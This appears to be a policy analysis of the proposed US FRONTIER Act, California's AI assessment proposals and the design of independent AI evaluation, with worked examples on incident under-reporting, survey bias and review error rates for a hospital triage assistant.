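In June 2026, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from that draft, with Trahan as co-author (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

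The bill's duties grow with the size of the company. A *frontier developer* has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A *large* frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. For a *very large* one, the revenue and spending thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to amend the law to cover a dangerous model trained with less computing power.

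A very large developer would have to undergo both of the bill's checks.

| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Has the developer followed its own safety framework? | Are the framework and the company's practices good enough? |
| Assessor | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | A licensed IVO |
| Who hires the assessor | The developer | The developer |
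| Who gets the report first | The developer | The developer and the Under Secretary, at the same time |
| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted report | A summary and a redacted report |

A company could pass the audit but do badly in the assessment. For example, its framework might require tests for hacking ability before a public release but only a brief check before internal use. If the company ran every test it promised, the auditor would have nothing to report. An IVO could still find the framework inadequate, because agents can attack other companies from inside a developer's own systems. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so the audit's value would depend partly on how demanding those requirements were.

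The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* mentions publication only for the audit, but the bill requires both reports to be published within 30 days of the developer receiving them. The developer makes the redactions and must explain them. More importantly, an IVO sends its full report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, which leaves the developer less room to soften it. The developer passes on a redacted copy of the audit report, but another clause requires it to give the Under Secretary an unredacted version of anything it redacts.

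IVOs would have much better access than METR had at OpenAI. A very large developer would have to give the IVO access to unredacted records, systems and staff whenever the IVO reasonably needed it, and the IVO would have to report any serious limits on its work. The assessment would also cover models that a company uses only internally, such as the research prototype behind the Hugging Face attack.

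But the assessments would take about 18 months to begin, even if an IVO with spare capacity was licensed on the day the licensing rules came out. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules, and developers would have a year to hire an IVO after the first one with spare capacity was licensed. If no suitable organisation applied for a licence, the duty to hire an IVO would never begin.

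### What counts as an acceptable risk

IVOs would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the bill, this means that its precautions are good enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each of them is. The bill gives no formula, but a natural reading is

anticipated benefits > probability of a catastrophe × harm if it happens.

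Suppose a model's anticipated benefits are worth $100 billion a year, and there is a 1 percent chance each year that it causes $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm is 0.01 × $5 trillion = $50 billion a year, less than the benefits, so the model meets the standard. Now suppose a $100 million repair would reduce the chance to 0.1 percent and the expected harm to $5 billion. The repair is clearly worth its cost, but an IVO wouldn't have to recommend it, because the bill requires IVOs to list the repairs necessary to meet the standard, and the model already meets it.

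The result also depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. If one IVO estimates the chance of the same catastrophe at 0.3 percent and another at 3 percent, the expected harm is $15 billion in the first report and $150 billion in the second. The first IVO would approve the model and the second would not, though both could be acting in good faith.

European regulators also weigh a medicine's benefits against its risks, but they have trial data on both, and the patients who bear the risks are mostly the ones who may benefit. A frontier model's users and owners get much of the benefit, while a cyberattack or an engineered disease could harm people who have never used the model.

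The bill's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out most everyday harm. It requires a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model helping somebody develop or release a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition would not cover a triage assistant that ranks thousands of elderly patients too low, one at a time. Kalkar and colleagues object that a system built around this definition would answer developers' questions better than those of the hospitals, schools and employers that use the models.

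### What happens after a poor assessment

Suppose an IVO reports that a developer's safeguards against cyberattacks are inadequate but that no catastrophe is imminent. The bill sets the following deadlines.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer and the Under Secretary receive the report |
| 14 | The developer must tell the IVO what it has done or intends to do |
| 21 | The IVO must say whether that is enough |
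| 30 | The developer must send the Under Secretary the IVO's opinion and publish the redacted report |
| About 180 | The next full report is due |

If the IVO judges that the developer isn't doing enough, the bill requires no further step before the next report. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment, but the model can stay in use throughout.

A developer can be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access, missing these deadlines or misleading the government. The list of violations doesn't include falling short of the standard or failing to make a recommended repair. The Under Secretary must also write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but this requirement appears in a list of rules for licensing and overseeing IVOs, so it is unclear how far the rules could bind developers.

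The compliance audit could have more direct consequences, because the bill requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. An audit that finds a serious breach could lead to a fine of up to $1 million a day or a court order. This gives developers a reason to keep the commitments in their frameworks vague.

Between scheduled reports, an IVO must send a supplemental report within seven days if new information or a change to a model undermines an earlier conclusion. The Under Secretary can also demand an assessment after a serious incident or a substantial change. These triggered reviews deal fairly well with suppliers who change a model halfway through a term, but they still produce only a report.

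### Emergency orders of 45 and 90 days

If an IVO decides that a model's shortcomings pose an *imminent* catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a present or impending one, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as it can and within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. The Secretary can also act without a referral.

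The process has two stages. The Secretary can first issue a provisional order, lasting at most 45 days, on a preliminary judgement, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, where the Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order. To keep the restrictions, the Secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order while the provisional one is still in force. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. Without a renewal, the two orders can stop a model for at most 135 days.

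The orders would be hard to evade because they would normally cover modified versions of the model and later models that the developer trains largely on its outputs. A violation could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the order to stop a model ends unless the Secretary renews it, and the model can then return to use. The developer therefore benefits if officials do not act because they are busy, unsure or under political pressure. This is close to the opposite of a renewal system for deployments, which would work more like Europe's conditional approvals for medicines, which end unless regulators renew them.

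There are good reasons to limit emergency orders. A government could misuse the power to shut down a major company's product on weak evidence, and a short expiry date forces it to keep justifying the decision. But these limits make the orders a poor remedy for a model that is probably too risky but not about to cause a disaster. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a draft bill that Anthropic has proposed to members of Congress would similarly let the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk.

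Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew each year or face a fine of $10,000 a day. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The bill doesn't require it to include a satisfactory assessment.

### The bill's prospects and the state laws it would override

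By December 2026 the bill had not become law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarised a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would reportedly expand incident reporting and add audits of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Democrats will control both chambers from January, which may help Trahan, but unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so she will have to introduce hers again.

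The bill's effect on state law is one of the main issues in the rewrite. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's office names the Illinois law as one of that version's targets. If Congress had passed it, developers could have escaped the Illinois audits before the first one took place. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. Comparing strictness could be difficult, because a state might require fewer assessments but set a tougher standard.

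Even the July version would leave states free to regulate organisations that use AI, as long as they imposed no duties on model developers. A state could require its own hospitals to review a triage assistant every two years, or set conditions for the AI systems its agencies buy.

### California's recommendations of November 2026

Two months after signing California's laws on voluntary independent assessment, Governor Newsom proposed making it compulsory. His proposal draws on recommendations from the Government Operations Agency, which consulted four outside experts and the state's emergency office. Under the plan, summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards, and companies would undergo independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development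 and deployment.

The state would license IVOs and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or expertise. IVOs would turn the state's standards into tests, assess developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu Agency report. The recommendations are less firm on who would choose the assessor. CalMatters reports that they only advise California to "consider" having officials assign IVOs.

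State officials could also order an immediate shutdown if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. A developer could challenge the order in court, but the order would take effect in the meantime. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger passed. As in the federal bill, a poor assessment would not justify a shutdown unless there was an emergency.

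Several smaller proposals would improve the evidence that assessors get. Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of the current 15 days. Whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees, which might have reassured some people who saw OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers in October. Developers would also have to show that they can shut down their models.

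A California proposal could work against the others by making audits more expensive. It would add a surcharge to the fees that AI companies pay their auditors and use the money for a public computing service. This would give companies a reason to buy less thorough audits, which would be a bigger problem if they could negotiate the scope of each assessment than if the state fixed it.

The plan covers only catastrophic risk. Its co-authors argue that a system of credentialed auditors for such risks will make it easier to test models for other harms later. That is plausible for the legal framework, such as licences and access rules, but less so for expertise, since a specialist in bioweapons may know little about hiring or hospital triage.

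None of this is binding unless the legislature, which was due to return on 7 December, passes new laws. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but his statement, as CalMatters quotes it, doesn't mention compulsory assessment.

### Who should choose and pay the assessor

Under the federal bill as introduced, developers would choose and pay their own IVOs. Scholl (2026), whose argument Kalkar and colleagues adopt, compares such arrangements to those between banks and credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate the securities they wanted to sell. If one agency wouldn't give a security the top rating, the bank could go to another. Investors relied on the ratings, and when the housing market collapsed, many top-rated securities turned out to contain very risky mortgages.

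Letting developers choose their IVO can distort the results even if every IVO is honest. Suppose a developer's safeguards are poor, and each IVO has a 30 percent chance of mistakenly judging them acceptable. If a regulator assigns the IVO, the developer has a 30 percent chance of a good report. If the developer can sound out four IVOs before hiring one, and they form their views independently, the chance that at least one would approve is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 percent.

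An IVO would also have very few clients. If its clients were five very large developers that paid it equally, offending one could cost it a fifth of its income. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies.

The federal bill has some protection against the kind of lenient ratings that preceded the 2008 financial crisis. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified fell short of the standard, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. The Under Secretary could also order a second assessment to check the first. But the credit rating agencies had official status too, so a licence alone would not prevent leniency. The threat of losing it would be a deterrent only if the Under Secretary regularly checked the IVOs' work.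 Lawsuits would add little pressure, because the bill makes IVOs immune from claims over a catastrophe except when their wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury.

Supporters of licensed private bodies argue that these bodies can bring in expertise that governments lack. Fathom, an organisation that promotes IVOs, found in a 2025 survey that 67 percent of Americans had a positive impression of the idea. The result may be flattering because Fathom was asking about its own proposal, and few respondents had probably thought about who would pay. Kalkar and colleagues also cite a survey by Smith, McKenzie and Jones (2026), whose respondents considered IVOs useful mainly for high-risk applications. Those respondents rated a mixture of IVOs and other checks at least as highly as IVOs alone for catching real harm.

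Kalkar and colleagues would keep private IVOs but take the choice away from the companies. Their proposal works as follows:

- Companies pay compulsory fees into a common fund, on a sliding scale.
- A separately governed administrator invites IVOs to bid by submitting their plans for the evaluation.
- An independent committee oversees the choice, comparing prices only among plans that are technically good enough.
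- The company can object to an IVO that is unqualified or has a conflict of interest, but it can't pick a replacement.
- The fund pays for completed stages of work, with no bonus for a good result or for finding more failures.
- A protected reserve pays for repeat tests, and neither the companies nor the original IVO can veto them.

They cite the board that oversees the auditors of American companies as a model, because the companies have to fund it. But those companies hire their own auditors, so the board is a precedent for compulsory fees but not for independent assignment of auditors. Britain's financial regulator is a better precedent, because it can appoint an expert to review a firm and make the firm pay. Drug companies' fees also help fund the US Food and Drug Administration, whose own staff review the companies' trial results.

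| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's choice, as in the FRONTIER Act | The developer | The developer | IVOs may compete to be lenient |
| Pooled fund, as Kalkar and colleagues propose | A fund administrator | Companies, through compulsory fees | It needs several new institutions |
| State assignment, which California may consider | State officials | Probably the developer | Officials may face political pressure |
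| Direct government assessment, as with medicines | Nobody, since the agency does the work | Taxpayers or companies' fees | The agency must recruit scarce experts |

Assigning IVOs to developers seems to matter more than pooling the fees. A developer that pays a fixed fee and can't choose its IVO has no easy way to reward leniency. A fund also protects against late payments and price disputes, but a state could begin with assignment and add a fund later. Direct assessment by a government inspectorate can fall years behind even when the inspectorate is fully independent, as happened with CQC's hospital inspections in England.

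No arrangement solves the shortage of assessors. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of qualified people is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier companies. They cite Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva (2026), who describe a "monoculture" of people with similar networks and similar views about AI risk. If only three organisations can do the work, and their staff trained together, choosing among them by lottery changes little. Rules on conflicts of interest would help somewhat. For example, Kalkar and colleagues would bar IVOs from selling advice to the companies they assess, and would bar evaluators from assessing a company if they or their close relatives own shares in it.

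### Evaluators inside the companies

While legislators debated these arrangements, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to place independent evaluators inside their companies and give them access similar to an employee's, including to unreleased models. Anthropic then partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to provide such evaluations. The same month, leading developers and the Trump administration entered a voluntary accord that Kalkar and colleagues describe as self-regulation.

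An *embedded evaluator*, who works at the developer's offices all year, could learn things that an outsider with six days on site would miss. The evaluator could notice a gradual change, ask for the right logs and know which engineer to talk to.

An embedded evaluator spends all year with the same colleagues, which makes it harder to write a harsh report about them. The company also controls the terms. Anthropic has promised "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks", which Kalkar and colleagues call vague. They also note tensions over what the evaluators may publish. Without a law, a company that disliked the findings could end the arrangement. Evaluators would be in a much stronger position if a regulator assigned them and the company couldn't remove them.

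### Who gets to read the findings

Under the federal bill, each IVO report would have two versions, a full one for the government and a redacted one for everyone else. Kalkar and colleagues would add levels of disclosure between their full report and their short public statement. When the company has to fix something, the relevant regulator or court would also get the full report. People settling a dispute would get the parts that concern it. Standards bodies and policymakers would get anonymous results from many evaluations to see which failures recur.

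The public could learn more from a short statement with compulsory sections than from a long, redacted report. If a developer redacts everything it can justify as a trade secret or a security risk, it may remove the sentence readers most need, whereas the statement must at least include the result. A statement alone would leave out the detailed evidence, so the two approaches would work better together.

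The proposal would help buyers most. Under the federal bill, a hospital that uses a frontier model in its triage assistant is entitled only to the public version, which covers the developer's catastrophic risks. Under the proposal, an IVO would evaluate the assistant itself, using the developer's information about the model and the hospital's records of how the assistant performs. The hospital would learn how well the model works with its own patients and staff, without seeing the developer's secrets.

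## What the cases show about evidence and its effect on decisions

A review of the triage assistant is of little use if its evidence can't support its conclusion or if nobody has to act on it. The cases so far differ widely on both points.

| Case | Assessor | Term | Main evidence | What the public sees | Who decides | What a bad finding can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado judges | Volunteer commissions | 4 to 10 years | Surveys, observation, written decisions, caseloads | Finding, vote count and narrative | Voters | Loss of office |
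| English hospitals | CQC | None | Inspections, routine data, surveys, complaints | Grades and reports | CQC | Warnings, restrictions or prosecution |
| EU medicines | EMA committees | 5 years, or 1 if conditional | Company's file, trials, side-effect reports | Assessment report | European Commission | Loss of authorisation |
| EU high-risk AI that needs a certificate | Notified body | Up to 4 or 5 years | Documents, tests, quality audits | For most listed uses, the certificate and its expiry date | Notified body | Loss of the certificate |
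| New York hiring software | Auditor whom the employer or vendor pays | 1 year | Selection rates by sex and race | Summary of results | Employer | Nothing under this law |
| Oakland police technology | Privacy Advisory Commission | Yearly review, but approval doesn't lapse | Police department's report | Reports and recommendations | City council | New limits or an end to use |
| AI Safety Index | Seven reviewers | None | Public documents, company survey | Average grades | Nobody in particular | Bad publicity |
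| Inquiry into OpenAI's agents | Three outside researchers | One-off | Internal logs, staff answers | Redacted report | OpenAI | Whatever OpenAI chooses |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Licensed IVO | At least every 6 months | Internal records, systems and staff | Summary and redacted report | Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | Temporary suspension |

The length of a term matters less than what happens if nobody acts before it ends. A European medicine on its first five-year authorisation loses that authorisation, while an English hospital keeps its old grade and Oakland's police keep their cameras.

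Under New York's law and the federal bill's IVO assessments, companies face penalties for skipping the review but not for a poor result, so the reviews affect decisions only if someone acts on the results.

Reviewers with the best access tend to face the tightest restrictions on what they publish, as comparing the OpenAI inquiry with the AI Safety Index shows. Colorado comes closest to combining good access with open publication, perhaps because judges do much of their work in public and have no trade secrets.

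### How much a clean record proves

Suppose reviewers check 20,000 uses of the triage assistant, spread evenly over the 20 months before the review, and find no serious failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If each use independently fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate, which is approximately

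3 / *n* = 3 / 20,000 = 0.00015, or 1 in 6,700.

In an emergency department with 200 arrivals a day, this limit still allows about 11 serious failures a year. It holds only if all 20,000 uses are comparable and reviewers would notice every failure, and it rises quickly otherwise.

| Situation | Uses that count | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers notice every failure | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Reviewers notice only half of all failures | 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 |
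| The supplier replaced the model in month 14, and reviewers notice every failure | 6,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| As above, but only for elderly patients with vague symptoms, 3 percent of the total | 180 | 1 in 60 |

A record that looks impressive for the whole hospital therefore gives little evidence of how well the new model ranks the patients it is most likely to get wrong. Combining records from many hospitals would help if the hospitals use the same version of the model in much the same way.

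More records don't help if the hospital never sees some of the outcomes. Mukundan and colleagues point out that employers mainly observe the performance of people they hired, so they learn little about how the people they rejected would have performed. Triage has a similar problem. A patient whom the assistant ranks as low priority may give up waiting, go home and collapse the next day near a different hospital. A patient ranked as urgent who recovers may have needed the fast treatment or may have been fine without it. Reviewers could search other hospitals' records for patients who left. To check whether urgent rankings were right, they could ask doctors to judge a random sample of cases without seeing the assistant's ranking.

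### How many incidents go unreported

Staff can notice failures that automatic monitoring misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. But the number of reports depends on how willing people are to report incidents as well as how many occur.

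Suppose the review body receives six reports about the triage assistant. If staff report one event in ten, there were about sixty events. A rival product at another hospital had twenty events, but staff there reported half of them, so the body received ten reports. Judged by reports, the rival looks worse even though it had a third as many events.

A reporting rate of one in ten isn't unusually low. In *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011) used a review of 5,375 patient records from 14 Dutch hospitals. Trained nurses and doctors had found 498 adverse events, which are injuries that result from care rather than from the illness. The researchers looked for these events in staff incident reports, informal and formal complaints, and legal claims, and found 18. The reported events were somewhat more severe on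 average, but there were so few that the difference could have been due to chance.

American hospitals did better in a later study, though they still failed to record many harmful events. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined harm to patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that the hospitals' own systems missed 49 percent of 266 harmful events, and that the status of another 16 percent was unclear. Staff hadn't considered 46 percent of the missed events to be harm.

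Even fewer events reach anyone outside the hospital. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, the hospitals had recorded 94 events. Federal or state rules required them to report 15 of those externally, and they reported five. If they volunteered no others, outside authorities heard about fewer than 2 percent of the original 266 events.

Reporting rates for side effects of medicines vary even more. The median in the table comes from a review of 37 studies in 12 countries, cited in *Why are there deadly drugs?* The other figures on medicines come from *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*.

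| Events | Share reported |
|---|---|
| Adverse events in 14 Dutch hospitals | 3.6% |
| Toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in Canada | 4% |
| Side effects of medicines, median of 37 studies | 6% |
| Severe allergic reactions to medicines other than antimicrobials, 80 patients | 47.5% |
| Severe skin reactions to medicines at one Australian centre | 71.6% |

Six reports would mean about eight events at the highest of these rates and about 167 at the lowest. A review body therefore shouldn't use a rate from another setting to estimate the number of events.

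It could instead measure the reporting rate where the assistant is in use. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* describes a method that hospitals already have for this. Reviewers select patient records that contain a warning sign, such as an abnormal laboratory result, and check whether care harmed the patient. For the triage assistant, a warning sign might be a low-priority patient who entered intensive care within a day. If the reviewers found 50 serious errors this way and staff had reported five of them, the local reporting rate for such errors would be about 10 percent.

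A sudden rise in reports is also ambiguous. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites research on American commercial aviation in which accidents helped to predict later increases in voluntary reports. It also cites interviews with pilots in Greece, who held back reports because they feared blame and damage to their careers. After a well-publicised death, nurses might report errors that they would have ignored a month earlier, and the assistant would appear to be getting worse because its users had become more careful.

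### What AI incident databases count

The two best-known public databases show rapid growth in recorded AI incidents. The AI Incident Database, whose human editors check each submission, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The OECD's monitor automatically collects news reports in several languages. The World Internet Conference counts about 2,700 incidents and hazards in the monitor for 2024, about 4,600 for 2025, and more than 4,600 for the first eight months of 2026.

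Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain why such counts can't show whether AI is becoming more dangerous. They mix together three factors, which a simple formula can separate:

recorded incidents = uses × harmful incidents per use × share recorded.

The number of recorded incidents can rise even as each use of AI becomes safer. If, over a year, use doubles, the rate of harm per use falls by 20 percent and the share of harms that reach a database rises by 30 percent, the number of records rises by a factor of 2 × 0.8 × 1.3 = 2.08. In the surveys that Stanford HAI reports, the share of organisations that said they had experienced an AI incident was 8 percent in both 2024 and 2025, but among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 percent.

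The incident databases depend heavily on the news. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which analyses 1,901 incidents, notes that media coverage favours large, English-speaking AI companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) observes that gradual harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event that a journalist can report. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that public interest in AI brings in more reports, while individual failures become less newsworthy as AI becomes routine. It suggests that under-reporting is the much larger problem.

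One entry in an incident database can also cover one person or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in conversations with American users who sought support. They found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The 2024 entries described one case each, but the 2025 entries covered an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases because some summarised many conversations. The researchers use such figures only as a lower limit on harm. They recommend giving no estimate if experts can't narrow it to within a factor of a hundred.

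Compulsory reporting could eventually provide better data, but it covers little so far. Mengesha and colleagues counted only two jurisdictions with AI-specific reporting duties in May 2026, the EU and California, with New York's to follow in 2027. None of these laws requires authorities to publish the reports. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which counts recommendations as well as duties, found 27 provisions on serious incidents and 78 confirmed gaps.

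Near misses are even harder to find. California requires frontier developers to report some dangerous deception by a model even if nobody is harmed, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses across AI. If nurses catch nearly all of the triage assistant's errors, those errors will probably never appear in a public database. Reviewers can use the databases to learn what has gone wrong with similar products, but they should not be reassured if they find no reports about this one.

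### How precisely a survey can compare two systems

Suppose 40 nurses rate the triage assistant's reliability on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.9. The 95 percent margin of error for their average rating is

1.96 × 0.9 / √40 = 0.28.

The assistant averages 3.8, and a rival with the same number of replies and the same spread averages 3.5. Each average has a margin of error of 0.28, so the margin for the difference between them is √2 × 0.28, or about 0.39, and a gap of 0.3 could easily be chance. With 70 replies for each system, the margin would fall to 0.3. An 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size would require about 140 replies for each system, and the department may not employ that many nurses.

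A ranking of products based on small surveys would therefore mostly reflect noise. But a small survey can still be useful without a precise average. If one nurse writes that the night shift uses the assistant for children, reviewers can check the logs the same day.

Collecting more replies reduces random error but not the error that arises when some people are more willing to answer than others. Suppose half of all nurses would rate the assistant 4 and the other half 2, so the true average is 3.0. If the satisfied nurses are three times as likely to reply, the survey average will be about 3.5, even with a large number of replies.

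| Replies | Average | 95% range | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3.5 | 3.23 to 3.77 | 3.0 |
| 4,000 | 3.5 | 3.47 to 3.53 | 3.0 |

The larger survey estimates the wrong number much more precisely. The replies don't reveal the problem, because a group with a true average of 3.5 whose members were all equally willing to reply could produce the same answers. Mukundan and colleagues give the general rule that if two explanations predict exactly the same observations, more observations of that kind can't show which is right.

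Reviewers need information about the nurses who didn't reply. They could choose some of them at random and interview them privately, away from the hospital. Suppose 60 percent of satisfied nurses and 20 percent of dissatisfied ones replied, so 40 percent replied overall. The nurses who stayed silent would average 2.67, and weighting each group by its size gives

0.4 × 3.5 + 0.6 × 2.67 = 3.0.

A few dozen such interviews would be more useful than thousands of extra volunteers. But they would fail if the nurses who stayed silent were too frightened to be honest even in private.

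### How many failed systems are really unfit

Even with good evidence, reviewers will make mistakes. Suppose 5 percent of deployed systems are unfit, and a review catches 60 percent of those and wrongly fails 5 percent of the rest. Among 2,000 systems, the review would catch 60 unfit ones, miss 40, and wrongly fail 95 fit ones.

| | Unfit | Fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the review | 60 | 95 | 155 |
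| Passes the review | 40 | 1,805 | 1,845 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

Only 60 of the 155 failed systems, about 39 percent, are unfit. The reviewers correctly pass about 95 percent of fit systems, but there are so many fit systems that those failed by mistake outnumber the unfit systems that fail. A pass also means less than it appears to, because it only lowers the chance that a system is unfit from 5 percent to 2.2 percent.

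If every failure led to automatic withdrawal, 95 hospitals would lose a fit triage assistant so that 60 could get rid of an unfit one. That would still be worthwhile if leaving an unfit assistant in use did more than about 1.6 times (95 / 60) as much harm as withdrawing a fit one. An assistant that misses heart attacks could easily exceed that threshold, unless the alternative is no triage at all.

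A second review of the failed systems would clear most of the fit ones. If it had the same error rates as the first review and its judgements were independent, it would fail 36 of the 60 unfit systems and about 5 of the 95 fit ones, so about 88 percent of the systems that failed twice would be unfit. The hospital could restrict the assistant while it waited for the second result. But the second review would also pass 24 unfit systems, and the calculation assumes that the second team doesn't repeat the first team's errors. It probably would repeat them if both teams relied on the same distorted survey.

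How far a failing rating can be trusted depends as much on the proportion of unfit systems as on the reviewers' skill. If 30 percent of systems were unfit, 84 percent of those that failed the same review would be unfit. The case for quick withdrawal is therefore stronger when the review followed a serious incident than when it was routine, because a system that has had a serious incident is more likely to be unfit.

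These error rates are invented, and none of the bodies in the first table appears to have measured its own. Two Colorado commissions reached opposite findings on the same judge, so the true rates may not be small. The calculation also treats fitness as a single quality. Mukundan and colleagues warn against averaging different kinds of evidence into one risk score, which could wrongly let shorter waiting times offset missed heart attacks.

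### How findings lead to decisions

A finding can affect a deployment through the law, through advice, through the operator's reputation, or through the choices of buyers and insurers.

| Route | Who acts | Best evidence from the cases | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal condition | A regulator or elected body ends permission | The EU refused to renew ataluren | Clear, but slow and rarely measured |
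| Advice | The deciding authority follows it | Colorado voters kept 99.7% of judges with positive recommendations and 63.6% of those with negative ones | Good for voters, mixed for officials |
| Reputation | The public chooses differently, or managers respond | One in ten people surveyed changed their choice of care home | Some effect on choices, little sign of safer care |
| Procurement | A buyer refuses a contract | Reports that councils might avoid badly rated care homes | Anecdotal |
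| Insurance | An insurer raises its price or refuses cover | None | Untested |

Legal conditions most clearly affect whether something stays in use, because a company can't ignore losing its permission. They work less well when the law requires only a procedure, such as reporting an incident or publishing an audit, because someone then has to check who should have complied.

Advice seems to work best when it arrives just before somebody has to make a decision, as in Colorado. The inspector general's recommendations on patient harm had no such deadline. The two federal agencies that received them agreed with several, but HHS OIG lists one as closed without implementation and the rest as still unimplemented. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* describes the latest results as similar to those of more than a decade earlier. Even a scheduled decision doesn't guarantee agreement with the advice, as Oakland's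 vote on the Flock cameras showed.

The evidence on reputation is weaker than the popularity of grades suggests. Grades influence some people's choice of care home, but nobody has clearly shown that they make English hospitals safer or AI companies more careful.

Procurement could be powerful because it doesn't need a new law. A hospital could write into its contract that it will pay for the triage assistant only while an independent finding is in force. But a small hospital may have little bargaining power over a large supplier, and a buyer who depends on a product may not want to hear that the product is unfit.

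Insurers could charge more for a system with a bad finding, which would give the operator a reason to fix it without anyone ordering a withdrawal. But the public incident data is too distorted to show insurers how often a system causes losses, which they need to know to set the price. An insurer's own records contain only the harms that turn into claims. Of the 9,432 usable reports that Christiaans-Dingelhoff and colleagues had from one year across the 14 Dutch hospitals, 270 were legal claims. If families never learn that software ranked elderly patients too low, they won't sue over it, and the insurer could charge a low premium for a dangerous assistant without losing money.

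## How a renewal review would work for a frontier model

Regulators, buyers and insurers need to know what a finding covers before they can act on it. This is difficult with frontier models because the same model can run in a chatbot, a coding tool and a hospital at once, and its developer may replace it within months.

### What to renew

The approval that comes up for renewal could cover a model version, a product, a particular use, or everything a developer operates.

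A model version is easy to identify, but it can be retired from one product long before another. GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT in March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI will keep offering it until April 2027 through its API, the interface other companies use to build models into their products. If an authority ended a model version's approval, every product would lose it, including those where it worked well.

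A product such as ChatGPT lasts longer, but people use it for both recipes and medical questions, so one finding could hardly cover every use. Approving the developer as a whole would also cover internal use and shared safeguards, as the assessments in the FRONTIER Act would. But withdrawing that approval would shut down everything the company runs, so officials would rarely be willing to do it.

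Kalkar and colleagues would limit a finding to the version and uses that the evaluators examined. They want it to apply to a defined service or decision process, not to a developer, model family or brand. The record would also list the system's connections to other software, the people affected, who has the authority to decide, and anything the evaluators left out. *AI Deployment Authorisation* similarly defines a deployment by six elements: the model, its data, the actions it can take, the people who oversee it, the technical controls and the intended use.

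Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, propose even narrower permissions for robots. Each permission covers one robot, one class of task and one site, and evidence from a hospital can't justify use in a private home.

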